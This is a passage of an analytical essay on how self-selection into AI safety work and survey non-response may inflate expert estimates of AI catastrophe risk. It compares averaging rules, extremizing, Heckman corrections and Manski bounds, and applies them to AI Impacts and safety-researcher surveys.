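New businesses often fail, and many psychologists and economists blame overconfidence. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested this with a game in which players decided simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for only a few of them. The payoff for entering depended on a player's rank among the entrants. Chance decided the ranks in some rounds, and scores on a test of skill decided them in others.

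More players entered when skill counted, although most correctly predicted how many rivals they would face. The increase was larger among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. Camerer and Lovallo concluded that players overrated themselves relative to others, and that these volunteers seemed to forget that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason.

Hogarth and Karelaia reply that even if nobody is overconfident, more people should enter when rank depends on skill than when it depends on chance. Someone ranked by chance has no reason to expect to beat the others, so she stays out if the market is small and failure is costly. If rank depends on skill and she has even a rough idea of her own, she has a reason to enter when she thinks she is good. In their simulation of a small market, 0.1% of people enter when they know nothing about their skill, and 6.7% enter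 when they know it well.

Their model gives each person a true skill and an estimate of it, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are noisy but right on average. Each person knows how unreliable her estimate is and enters the market only if she expects to gain. A founder succeeds if her true skill is above a threshold, and earns more the further she exceeds it. If she fails, she loses what she invested. Hogarth and Karelaia simulated 50,000 populations of 100 people for each set of assumptions. In the market shown here, 31% of people have enough skill to succeed.

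| Correlation between estimate and true skill | Average error of the whole population | Share entering | Entrants who fail | People staying out who would have succeeded | Entrants' average overestimate of their skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 17% | 7% | 18% | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 11% | 35% | 26% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | −0.9 | 1.7% | 20% | 30% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | +0.9 | 38% | 50% | 19% | 1.4 |

In the second row, people are right about themselves on average, but entrants overrate themselves by 0.9 standard deviations and 35% of them fail. In the third row, most people underrate themselves, yet those who enter still overrate themselves. A researcher who surveyed only founders would find overconfidence in both cases, and she would find even more if she surveyed only founders who failed. People enter this market only if they estimate their skill to be well above the level required for success,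 so everyone who enters and then fails must have overrated themselves.

The fifth column counts mistakes that nobody observes, such as when an overly modest cook never opens what would have been a good restaurant. Greater confidence would reduce these missed opportunities but lead to more visible failures, whereas better knowledge of one's own skill would reduce both.

The model doesn't explain everything people attribute to overconfidence. Its unbiased founders enter only when they expect a profit, so as a group they make money even though many fail. If founders as a group lost money, some other motive or a real bias would have to explain why they entered. The reply also doesn't account for the volunteers in the experiment, because a player who reasoned correctly would expect other volunteers to be skilled too.

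Surveys of real founders show a similar blind spot. In one that Hogarth and Karelaia cite, 81% of 2,994 entrepreneurs thought their own chance of success was at least 70%, and a third were certain they would succeed. But only 39% gave businesses like theirs at least a 70% chance. The owners of those other businesses had selected themselves in the same way, so founders who understood this should on average have rated those businesses' chances about as highly as their own.

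Whether the founders were too optimistic about themselves depends on what counts as failure. Their answers imply that they put their chance of success at 67% or more on average. One study that Hogarth and Karelaia cite found that 75% of new businesses don't survive five years, which would make the founders far too optimistic. Another found that about half close within four years, but that a third of those owners regard the business as successful when it closes. If those closures don't count as failures, only 33% fail, and the founders may have been nearly right.

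### A probability that nobody can score

In the founders' model, as in the threshold model, unbiased noise is enough to make entrants overestimate on average. But each founder estimates her own skill, while everyone in AI safety estimates the same risk. Founders in the model adjust for noise before they act, and their adjusted beliefs are correct on average. In the earlier example with two equally likely worlds, the AI safety field's average was still too high after the same adjustment.

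The incentives to speak also differ. Analysts who are pessimistic about a company keep quiet, which protects their relationship with it, so the published record is too optimistic. People who consider the risk of AI catastrophe low usually have no such relationship to protect, but they have little reason to publish and may find other subjects more interesting, so the record on AI risk is more likely to be too pessimistic.

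The biggest difference is that AI risk experts get far less feedback. Analysts can compare their forecasts with announced earnings four times a year, and in Scherbina's data the inflated forecasts fell as each announcement approached. Founders' failures are visible within a few years. An estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe can be checked against at most one outcome, which may do little to show whether the risk is 2%, as in the running example, or 19%, as the field believes. The probability of no catastrophe is 98% in the first case and 81% in the second, so if none happens, the odds shift towards 2% by a factor of only 1.2. Shifting them by a factor of 20 would take 16 such outcomes, the number of earnings announcements an analyst sees from a single company in four years.

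Researchers could get some of this feedback by asking safety researchers and outsiders about nearer events, such as how many serious AI accidents will occur next year. With enough questions, they could test whether safety researchers overestimate the danger, and whether their overestimates, like those of analysts, are largest where people disagree most. But the test would probably understate the bias about catastrophe. People enter the field because of their beliefs about catastrophe, so their errors about next year's accidents would be biased only to the extent that the two kinds of error are correlated.

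## Mean, median and log-odds averages of a selected group

Nobody can score estimates of AI catastrophe against outcomes, so a reader who wants a single number has to combine them by a fixed rule. The averages so far have mostly been of log-odds, but surveys usually report a median or an ordinary mean. The three can give quite different answers.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) imagines a meteorologist who must tell a governor how likely a hurricane is to hit Miami. She trusts three weather models equally, and they put the chance at 10%, 25% and 70%. The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by three, which gives 35%. The median is the middle value, 25%. The log-odds average converts each probability to log-odds, takes the mean and converts the result back:

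average log-odds = (1/*n*) × Σ ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here the average log-odds is −0.82, or a probability of 31%. Multiplying the three odds and taking the cube root gives the same answer, so forecasters also call this rule the geometric mean of odds.

### The case for each rule

The arithmetic mean is correct when the estimates describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of a claim about "Cambridge" that has a 30% chance of being true if the speaker means the English city and an 80% chance if she means the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true.

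Forecasters often measure accuracy by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that the arithmetic mean of a group's forecasts never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average, because squaring penalizes large errors disproportionately. This argument doesn't apply to the log-odds average.

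*Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that log-odds averages can also fail to add up to 100%. Suppose that exactly one of three things will happen, and that each of three experts gives 80% to a different one and 10% to each of the others. The log-odds average is 27% for each outcome, or 81% in total. The arithmetic mean is one third for each, which adds up to 100%.

A few extreme answers hardly move the median. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used thirty forecasts per question from a forecasting tournament and found that the median generally did better than the mean. In a small group, however, the median depends heavily on whose answer happens to fall in the middle.

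The log-odds average suits the running example best because the errors there are symmetric in log-odds. It also limits the effect of uninformative answers. If four people put a risk at 5% and a fifth says 50% because she has no idea, the arithmetic mean rises to 14%, but the log-odds average rises only to 8.7%. A method based on log-odds also has some support from human forecasts. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) pooled the forecasts of over 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events. Their formula, which has one adjustable parameter, beat several widely used rules.

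Recent tests with AI forecasters find little difference between the simple averaging rules. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a single forecast had an average Brier score of 0.1182, the mean of ten forecasts scored 0.1140, and the median of ten scored 0.1138. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,121 pairs of language models against a third model that was better than either. The arithmetic mean of the pair matched or beat the third model in 70 cases, and the log-odds average did so in 52. Combining the pair's probabilities with weights learned from past questions raised the number to 315. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) likewise found that learned combinations of 15 language models did better than any of the simple rules. But researchers can only learn such weights from questions whose answers are known, so they can't learn them for AI catastrophe.

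These contests also provide little evidence about which rule is best for small probabilities. If the true risk is 2%, someone who reports 4.8% worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0008, less than a fifth of the improvement *AIA Forecaster* gained by averaging ten forecasts. But a policymaker who relied on her report would think the risk was more than twice as high as it is.

### Why the mean is too high without any selection

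In the running example, the arithmetic mean of everyone's estimates, including those of people who stay out of the field, is 4.8%. This is more than twice the true risk of 2%, even though there is no selection and the errors are symmetric in log-odds.

For example, suppose the true value is 2% and two people's estimates are off by 1.5 in log-odds, one too high and the other too low. Their estimates are 8.4% and 0.45%, with a mean of 4.4%. The overestimate is 6.4 percentage points above the truth, but the underestimate is only 1.5 points below it, because an estimate can't be below zero. In the whole population, the 13% of people with estimates above 10% contribute more than half of the mean.

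*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the same effect at the other end of the scale. If the true value is 99%, there is far more room for error below it than above. Random error therefore pulls the arithmetic mean towards 50% from either side. It doesn't move the median, because half the errors are still positive and half negative.

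In the survey of 75 researchers run in parallel with Bensinger's, the median was 10% and the mean 23%, so reporting the mean instead of the median would more than double the stated risk. If the log-odds were normally distributed and centered on the log-odds of 10%, a standard deviation of about 2.4 would produce that gap.

Whether 4.8% is a mistake depends on what the estimates represent. If each estimate described a different possible world, one of which had to be ours, the arithmetic mean would be the right summary, as in the Cambridge example. In the running example, the estimates are noisy readings of a single risk, so the right summary is their centre.

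### The three rules inside the field

The table shows the result of each averaging rule for the whole population, the people who enter the field and the people who stay out. In the last column, people also join the field for other reasons, such as pay, and the correlation between their estimates and their inclination to enter is 0.5. The true risk is 2% throughout.

| Rule | Everyone | Entrants | People who stay out | Entrants who also had other reasons |
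|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.8% | 21% | 2.4% | 11% |
| Median | 2.0% | 17% | 1.6% | 6.5% |
| Log-odds average | 2.0% | 19% | 1.4% | 6.5% |

The entrants' median is the lowest of their three figures because the threshold cuts off one side of the curve. Most entrants are bunched just above 10%, and a thin tail of very worried people raises the arithmetic mean and the log-odds average but not the median. The tail affects the arithmetic mean most.

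Among the entrants, the choice of averaging rule changes the result by at most four points, whereas selection raises even the lowest of the three averages by almost fifteen. The three averages are also closer together for the entrants than for the whole population. The arithmetic mean is 2.4 times the log-odds average for the population but only 1.1 times for the entrants, because their estimates are much less spread out. Trying all three rules would therefore make the field's answer look stable without revealing the effect of selection.

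When people also join the field for other reasons, estimates within it stay more spread out and the choice of average matters more. The mean is then nearly twice the median, so two surveys of the same field could seem to disagree only because one reports the mean and the other the median.

### Trimming the outliers

Researchers who distrust an average often discard the most extreme answers. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the members' answers lowers the log-odds average from 19% to 18%. Trimming further from both ends eventually leaves the median, 17%.

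Dropping only the high answers wouldn't be enough either, because every member's estimate is above 10%. Any rule whose result lies between the lowest and highest estimates therefore gives more than 10%, however it weights the members. The estimates that would balance the field's errors belong to people who never joined it, and no way of combining the members' answers can supply them.

In ordinary forecasting, trimming and medians work because errors fall on both sides of the truth. Baron and colleagues explicitly assume this in their model. They grant that the assumption could be wrong in either direction but see no reason to think it is. They suggest testing it against a specific explanation of why it might fail, and self-selection is one such explanation.

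### Extremizing

One popular adjustment does move a pooled estimate outside the range of its members. To extremize is to push the estimate away from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a factor *a* greater than 1. In terms of probability, *p* becomes

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

Baron and colleagues give two reasons for doing this. It roughly undoes the pull of random error on the arithmetic mean. It also corrects for the caution of forecasters who know they have only part of the evidence and so keep their estimates closer to 50% than they would if they had all of it. If they have different parts, the group has more evidence than any one member, so its pooled estimate should be more confident than their individual estimates.

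Tammet and colleagues work out an extreme case. A claim starts with an even chance, and two calibrated reports based on independent evidence each put it at 80%. The mean, median and log-odds average are all 80%, but the correct combined probability is 94%, obtained by doubling the log-odds of 80%.

In Baron and colleagues' data, from a project in which nearly 2,000 people forecast international events, the best extremizing factor for people who rated themselves as relatively expert was 2.43 for the mean and 1.78 for the median. For the less expert, the factors were 3.08 and 2.34. Extremizing the experts' mean improved its Brier score from 0.187 to 0.148, a much larger difference than those between the simple rules in the tests above. The researchers have also found cases where the best factor is below 1, presumably because people's judgments were already too extreme. *Combining Probability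 Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that a small amount of extremizing is more likely to help than to harm, but that no amount is certain to help. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises concerns about the freedom to choose the factor.

Extremizing the field's 19% by doubling its log-odds gives 5.2%, which is much closer to the true risk of 2%. This doesn't show that extremizing corrects for selection, because it helped only because selection had pushed the estimate up and extremizing happened to push it down. A factor of 2.7 would give 2%. With the same threshold and the same private errors, the factor would have to be 3.9 if the true risk were 0.1% and 2.2 if it were 10%, so we would have to know the true risk to choose the factor.

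If the field's average is above 50%, extremizing adds to the error from selection. Suppose the true risk is still 2%, but people join only if they think a catastrophe more likely than not. The entrants then average 62%, and extremizing by doubling their log-odds raises this to 72%. The effect is smaller when the true risk is 50% and the threshold for joining is 10%. The entrants then average 55%, and extremizing raises this to 61%.

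A deeper problem is that the direction in which extremizing should move the average depends on where people are assumed to have started. Extremizing away from 50% makes sense if people would start at 50% without evidence. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) instead moves the average away from the prior, the probability that the experts held before they saw their evidence. Suppose that everyone in the running example started from a prior of 2%. The field's 19% is then 2.45 above the prior in log-odds, and doubling that distance gives 73%, whereas doubling the distance from 50% gives 5%. Tammet and colleagues' formula for independent evidence also gives 73% for two members who each say 19%, because it multiplies their odds and divides once by the prior odds.

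The 73% would be correct if two people picked at random had each found independent evidence that justified 19%. But members of the field agree partly because anyone who disagreed stayed out, so their agreement is much weaker confirmation than the formula assumes. Shared evidence further weakens the case for extremizing, since *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* finds that it is best not to extremize at all when the experts' information is fully correlated.

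### Weighting the groups by size

The missing estimates can come only from the people who stayed out or from a model of them. If a survey reaches both groups, we can weight each group by its share of the population. In the running example, 12.9% of people are in the field with average log-odds of −1.447, and 87.1% are outside with an average of −4.255:

0.129 × (−1.447) + 0.871 × (−4.255) = −3.89

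This is 2%, the true risk. If we gave the two groups equal weight, as a debate with one speaker from each side does, we would get 5.5%.

Weighting doesn't fix a poor choice of averaging rule. Combining the two arithmetic means in the same proportions gives 4.8%, the mean for the whole population, and combining the two medians in log-odds gives 2.2%. To get the population's exact median, we would have to weight each answer and then take the weighted median.

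The shares don't have to be very accurate, which is useful because it's hard to say who could have joined. If we wrongly assumed that the field made up 30% of the population, we would get 3.2%, and if we assumed 1%, we would get 1.4%. Both are far closer to the truth than any average of members alone, because most of the weight goes to the outsiders, who are nearly right in this example. Any error that both groups share would remain.

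If a survey reached only members, we would have to model the cut-off instead and subtract the selection bias it implies.

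## Correcting a survey of a self-selected group

A survey of AI safety researchers can miss low estimates of AI risk for two reasons. Some people with low estimates never entered the field, and some who did enter don't answer surveys. The threshold model covers only the first reason. The second affects surveys of any group, including machine-learning researchers.

If the more worried half of any group is twice as likely to reply as the less worried half, a survey of the field's members in the running example would give 22% instead of 19%, and a survey of the whole population would give 3.0% instead of 2%. The second error is more than twice as large in log-odds, because the population's opinions are more spread out. Uneven response therefore distorts a broad survey more than a survey of people who already agree.

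### How AI risk surveys recruit

For their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before and found working email addresses for 18,459. They announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. The table compares the response with that of other surveys of AI researchers.

| Survey | Whom the organisers invited | Replies | Response rate |
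|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | A random half of the authors at two machine-learning conferences | 738 | 17% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences | 524 | 20% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | Authors at computational linguistics conferences | 327 | 5% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | AI researchers | About 4,250 | 4% |

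AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a 15% response rate as broadly typical or high for a survey of this kind. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. But a survey with a typical response rate can still be heavily biased if the people who reply differ from those who don't.

Grace and colleagues checked for such differences using public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. These gaps distort the result only if the groups hold different views. The median estimate of extinction risk was the same for industry and academic researchers but higher for people who had studied in Asia,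 so a higher response rate from Asia would probably have raised the survey's estimate of that risk.

These traits do not include worry about AI itself. AI Impacts addresses that more directly by pointing to the respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate for the probability of extinction was 5%, the same as for all respondents. They are unlikely to have taken part because of a long-standing fear of AI, so this is good evidence that people with such a fear did not produce the 5% median. It is weaker evidence about sceptics, who may have stayed away because they disliked the survey.

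At least one researcher declined after reading the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some asked respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. Another critic, Tim van Erven, answered and later regretted it, so the results include his scepticism. Margaret Mitchell, who ignored her invitation, objected that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and a correction for non-response cannot account for people who were never invited.

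In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they were declining the survey. Only twelve did, and two of them mentioned consequences they expected from such research. A very small informal poll suggested that about 10% of non-respondents might decline because of their opinions, a figure AI Impacts considers unlikely. Even if it were right and all of those people would have answered close to zero, the median answer would still be 5% as long as the other non-respondents resembled the respondents.

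### Heckman's correction

These checks compare respondents with non-respondents on traits that researchers can look up. A method from economics can also correct for differences in the estimates themselves. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman 1977, a working paper published in revised form in 1979) treats selection bias as the result of leaving a variable, the inverse Mills ratio, out of a calculation.

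The method needs one equation for being observed and another for the estimate. For a survey, they work as follows.

1. Let *W* be a person's inclination to reply, on a standard normal scale. She replies if *W* > *t*, where the cut-off *t* depends on recorded facts such as how much the organisers offered to pay her.
2. Her estimate in log-odds is μ + σ*Z*, where μ is the average of everyone invited and *Z* is a standard normal variable. The correlation between *Z* and *W* is ρ.
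3. Among people with the same cut-off, the average estimate of those who reply is therefore μ + ρσλ(*t*), by the same reasoning as for people who join a field partly because of their beliefs.
4. In the first stage, the researcher uses the recorded facts to model who replied and who did not. This is usually a probit model, which assumes a normal curve. It gives her a *t*, and so a λ, for every respondent.
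5. In the second stage, she fits a straight line to the respondents' estimates, with λ as the explanatory variable. The slope of the line is ρσ and its height at λ = 0 is μ, the corrected average.

At λ = 0 everyone replies, so the second stage extends a line from the observed response rates to a response rate of 100%. If ρ is zero, the line is flat and the ordinary average is unbiased, even if hardly anyone replies.

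The first stage requires information about people who did not reply. Heckman calls a sample "censored" if researchers can use it to estimate each person's probability of being observed, and "truncated" if they can't. AI Impacts kept a list of everyone it invited, so its sample is censored. A survey of a field's members is truncated unless someone counts the people who could have joined the field.

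Heckman tested the method on 1,735 married women, 812 of whom had worked for pay in 1966. He found strong evidence that selection distorted estimates of how many hours women would work, but little evidence that it distorted estimates of their hourly wages. A correction can therefore show that a suspected bias is small.

### From a raw to a corrected average

Imagine that a researcher invites 2,000 AI experts, offers $500 to a randomly chosen half and offers nothing to the rest.

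| | No payment | $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Replied | 100 | 400 |
| Inverse Mills ratio λ | 1.755 | 0.966 |
| Average estimate in log-odds | −2.576 | −3.167 |
| Average estimate as a probability | 7.1% | 4.0% |

The average of all 500 replies is 4.5%. But the unpaid respondents are more worried than the paid ones, even though chance decided who was offered payment. This is probably because worried people will reply without being paid, while payment also brings in people who are less worried.

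With only two groups, the straight line runs through two points. Its slope is the difference in average estimates divided by the difference in λ:

ρσ = (−2.576 + 3.167) / (1.755 − 0.966) = 0.75

Subtracting the bias from the paid group's average gives

μ = −3.167 − 0.75 × 0.966 = −3.89

which is 2.0%. The unpaid group gives the same answer.

The correction makes the result less precise. If σ is 1.5, the 95% confidence interval for the raw average runs from 4.0% to 5.1%, which excludes the right answer. The corrected interval is wider, from about 1.3% to 3.1%, because it includes the uncertainty in λ, which is also estimated. Standard software output for the second stage omits this uncertainty, so Heckman derived a separate formula that accounts for it.

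### Something that affects replies but not beliefs

The example works because the payment changed who replied without changing what anyone believed. Economists call this requirement an exclusion restriction: at least one variable must belong in the equation for who is observed but not in the equation for the estimate. In Heckman's study, having young children made a woman less likely to work, but he assumed it did not affect the wage she could earn.

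Suppose instead that the researcher had offered all 2,000 people the same payment and 500 had replied, with an average of 4.5%. Everyone would then have the same λ, 1.27, so she would have only one point and could draw any line through it. The corrected average would be 4.5% if ρσ is 0, 1.8% if it is 0.75, and 0.7% if it is 1.5, and she would have no reason from the averages to prefer one of these.

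Software may still produce an answer if she adds a trait such as seniority, which could affect both who replies and what they believe. The calculation can then separate seniority's direct effect on beliefs from the selection bias only because λ is a very slightly curved function of *t*. When the response rate rises from 10% to 20%, λ falls by 0.81 per unit decrease in *t*, and when it rises from 20% to 30%, λ falls by 0.76 per unit. The whole correction would depend on this curvature, which comes from assuming a normal distribution and would be different for another distribution.

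A correction for entry into the field could use whether a person's university had an AI safety group. A group makes it easier to find a job in the field, but it also teaches the arguments for worrying. Suppose 10% of students at universities without a group enter the field, compared with 40% at universities with one, and a group doubles the odds that students at its university give to catastrophe. With the other numbers as in the survey example, the true average is 2% at universities without a group and 3.9% at those with one, and the raw average of those who enter is 7.6%. The correction would raise it to 8.7%, further from the truth. A researcher would mistake the groups' effect on beliefs, having assumed there was none, for a sign that worried people are less likely to enter. Worried students may also be the ones who start such groups.

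Close admission decisions are more promising, because small chance differences in scoring separate the applicants just above a training programme's cut-off from those just below it. The programme will teach its own arguments, so the researcher would have to use estimates recorded at application. But if the form asked every applicant for an estimate, she could average the answers without a correction. Either way, she would learn only about people who had already chosen to apply.

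Randomised survey payments are the best of the three, because random assignment makes the groups alike and $500 is unlikely to change anyone's view of extinction. But the payment has to raise the response rate substantially. If it raised the rate only from 15% to 17%, with 1,000 people in each group, the corrected interval would run from about 0.002% to over 90%. In 2022 AI Impacts varied the logos on its invitations, and one of them was the logo of MIRI, which is known for its pessimism about AI. The logos made no systematic difference to the response rate, so they could not serve as the excluded variable. AI Impacts adds that this was not a careful experiment.

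Payments would also correct only for which members of a field answer. If a researcher paid every member enough to reply, she would learn what they all believe, but nothing about the beliefs of people who never joined the field.

### Fitting the missing part of the curve

When researchers have no information about the people missing from a survey, they can estimate the missing answers from the shape of the answers they have. Hayes and Levine (2000), in *An Approach to Adjusting Analysts' Consensus Forecasts for Selection Bias*, assumed that published earnings forecasts come from a normal curve with part cut off. They fitted the curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the one that made the observed forecasts most probable. The centre of the full curve predicted earnings more accurately, and with less bias, than the mean or median of the published forecasts.

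But Hayes and Levine could check the fitted curve against announced earnings, which would have exposed an error in its assumed shape. Estimates of AI catastrophe cannot be checked this way.

Even when the assumed curve has the right shape, the method needs a lot of data. If a researcher fitted a truncated normal curve to the 129 members' estimates in the running example and knew that the threshold was 10%, her 95% interval for the true risk would run from roughly 0.06% to over 40%. With 1,000 members it would still run from 0.6% to 6.9%, because different true risks can produce nearly identical distributions of members' estimates. Knowing how many people never joined would help her more than surveying several hundred extra members. If she also knew that the 129 members came from a population of 1,000, the interval would narrow to roughly 1.4% to 2.8%.

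More data doesn't help if the researcher assumes the wrong shape for the distribution of errors. For example, if the errors follow a Laplace distribution but the researcher fits a truncated normal curve, the curve comes closest to the exponential upper tail when its centre is infinitely far below the threshold. With enough members, the researcher would conclude that the risk was practically zero, whether it was 2% or 0.1%.

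### Reweighting and worst cases

Pollsters usually correct for non-response by weighting groups, such as men and women, by their shares of the people invited. This works if the people who reply in each group have the same views, on average, as those who don't. AI Impacts has the data to reweight by gender, region and employer, but its checks suggest this would change little. Reweighting can't correct the average if worried people are more likely to reply whatever their gender or region.

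The economist Charles Manski proposed calculating the range of answers the data allow without assuming anything about the people who didn't reply. Suppose 17% of the people invited reply and half of them say yes to some question, so that 8.5% of everyone invited has said yes. If all the non-respondents would have said no, the true share of yes answers among everyone invited is 8.5%. If they would all have said yes, it is 8.5% plus 83%, or 91.5%. The true share can lie anywhere in between.

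In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. By the same calculation, the share among everyone invited lies between 9% and 94%. The median has no useful bounds, because most of the people invited didn't respond, and their answers could put it anywhere.

AI Impacts uses similar worst-case reasoning about people who started the survey but did not finish. Even if the least worried 5% dropped out and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the second question about extinction, the median would still be 5%. But another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. If all of them would have answered below 5%, the share answering at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%, and the median would be just below 5%. It is very unlikely that all 492 were sceptics, so people who left after opening the survey probably did not skew the headline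 figure much. The roughly 15,000 who never opened it are a much larger source of uncertainty.

Modest assumptions narrow the bounds considerably. If we assume that non-respondents are no more worried than respondents, the range in the first example shrinks from 8.5–91.5% to 8.5–50%. If we also assume that non-respondents are at least half as likely as respondents to say yes, it shrinks to 29–50%. Readers can judge these assumptions more easily than they can judge a correction that depends on the shape of a curve.

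A higher response rate also narrows the bounds, because their width equals the share of people who don't reply. A small sample with an 80% response rate would produce a range of only 20 percentage points, so in the worst case it is more informative than a sample ten times as large with a 15% response rate.

### What a correction for AI risk would need

There seems to be no published Heckman correction of AI risk estimates. Grace and colleagues compare respondents with non-respondents, but report no reweighted figures and no selection model. They did run part of the experiment needed for such a correction. Before the main 2023 survey, they offered $50 to one random group of about 1,000 people and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group.

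AI Impacts used this pilot to decide whether to pay people, but the same data could help correct the estimates. An analyst would compare the paid group's answers with those the unpaid group gave before it was also offered payment. That offer came after only a few days, and the correction would be precise only if payment made a large difference to the response rate. AI Impacts suggests estimating the remaining bias by paying some people much more than $50. At $500 each, 400 replies would cost $200,000, about twice what AI Impacts says it spent on $50 payments.

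To correct the response filter, a researcher needs at least a list of everyone invited, a record of which randomly assigned offer each person received, and the estimates of those who replied. To correct for entry into the field, she would need a list of people who had considered joining, a record of who joined, and a nearly random factor that made joining easier for some of them without changing their beliefs. The second list is much harder to compile. A researcher who had it would do better to ask everyone on it for an estimate, because each answer from someone outside the field makes the result depend less on a model.

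Without such data, a survey could still report how its result changes with ρ, the correlation between worry and replying. At a response rate of 15% and a σ of 1.5, a reported 5% corresponds to about 4.0% among everyone invited if ρ is 0.1, and to about 2.5% if ρ is 0.3. If worried people are slightly less likely to reply, with a ρ of −0.1, it corresponds to about 6.2%.

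## Whether selection can explain the gap between machine-learning and safety researchers

Nobody has the data to correct properly for who enters AI safety, but existing surveys allow a rougher test. Machine-learning researchers and safety researchers give different estimates of the risk, and the threshold model predicts how far apart the estimates of two such groups should be.

### What each group answered

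AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues four times. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results. About 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Their median estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

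In 2023 the same question produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median then doubled while the mean rose by only two points, probably because respondents tend to choose round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. Even in 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, depending on how Grace and colleagues worded the question.

The table sets these figures beside those for safety researchers.

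| Group | Date | Answers | What they estimated | Median | Mean | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI, at any time | 5% | 16% | |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | 1,489, over three versions of the question | The same | 10% | 18% | 1–25% |
| Safety researchers, Bensinger's survey | May 2021 | 44 | A drastically less valuable future because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | 40% | |
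| Safety researchers, parallel survey | 2021 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse, at any time | 10% | 23% | |
| Safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | 34% | 14–50% |

The two groups never answered the same question in these surveys. The safety leaders could count nuclear war or a pandemic, which would raise their answers, but they had to leave out anything after 2100, which would lower them. In the parallel survey, the median fell from 10% to 5% when the question covered only the next 50 years.

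Some other recent figures are too different to use. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, nearly all with at least two years of work on AI risk, about 24 kinds of danger. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they thought 18 of these were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But a $100 billion loss counted as a catastrophe, and a loss that size could leave nearly everyone alive. The Harvard audience surveyed by Kestin and Soares answered almost the same question as the AI researchers, but it doesn't represent either machine-learning or safety researchers.

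The AI researchers' figures may also be out of date. In December 2024, 34% of respondents said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic, and 34% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The surveys asked different questions, but if researchers have become more worried since 2024, the current gap is smaller than the one calculated below.

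### The gap that the model predicts

Let *s* be the share of people who enter the field. In the threshold model *s* equals 1 − Φ(α), so the two groups' averages are

entrants' average = θ + σφ(α)/*s*

outsiders' average = θ − σφ(α)/(1 − *s*)

Subtracting the second from the first removes the true risk:

gap = σφ(α) / [*s*(1 − *s*)]

If 1% of people enter, α is 2.33, the curve's height there is 0.0267, and the gap between the means is 2.69σ. The gap between the medians is 2.59σ, so it makes little difference that surveys usually report medians.

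The older figures, 5% for AI researchers and 30% for safety researchers, are 2.10 apart in log-odds, so a σ of 0.78 would produce the whole gap. The newer figures, 10% and 25%, are only 1.10 apart and require a σ of 0.41. A σ of 0.41 would put about two thirds of researchers' odds within a factor of 1.5 of the centre. Researchers disagree far more than that, so selection could easily account for the gap.

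Nobody knows the exact share of people who enter, but it hardly matters because the gap is 3.4σ if one person in a thousand enters and still 2.0σ if one in ten does.

The model predicts too large a gap. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for a December 2024 survey of researchers, evidently the one by AI Impacts. These imply a σ of 2.59, or 1.63 if we use only the upper half of the answers, which matters more in determining who enters the field. Even with the smaller value, a strict threshold that admitted 1% of people would produce a gap of 4.4. If outsiders averaged 10%, safety researchers would average 90%, and nobody with an estimate below about 84% would join. But three quarters of the safety leaders put the risk at 50% or less.

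If belief is only one reason for entering, the gap shrinks in proportion to ρ, the correlation between people's estimates and their inclination to enter:

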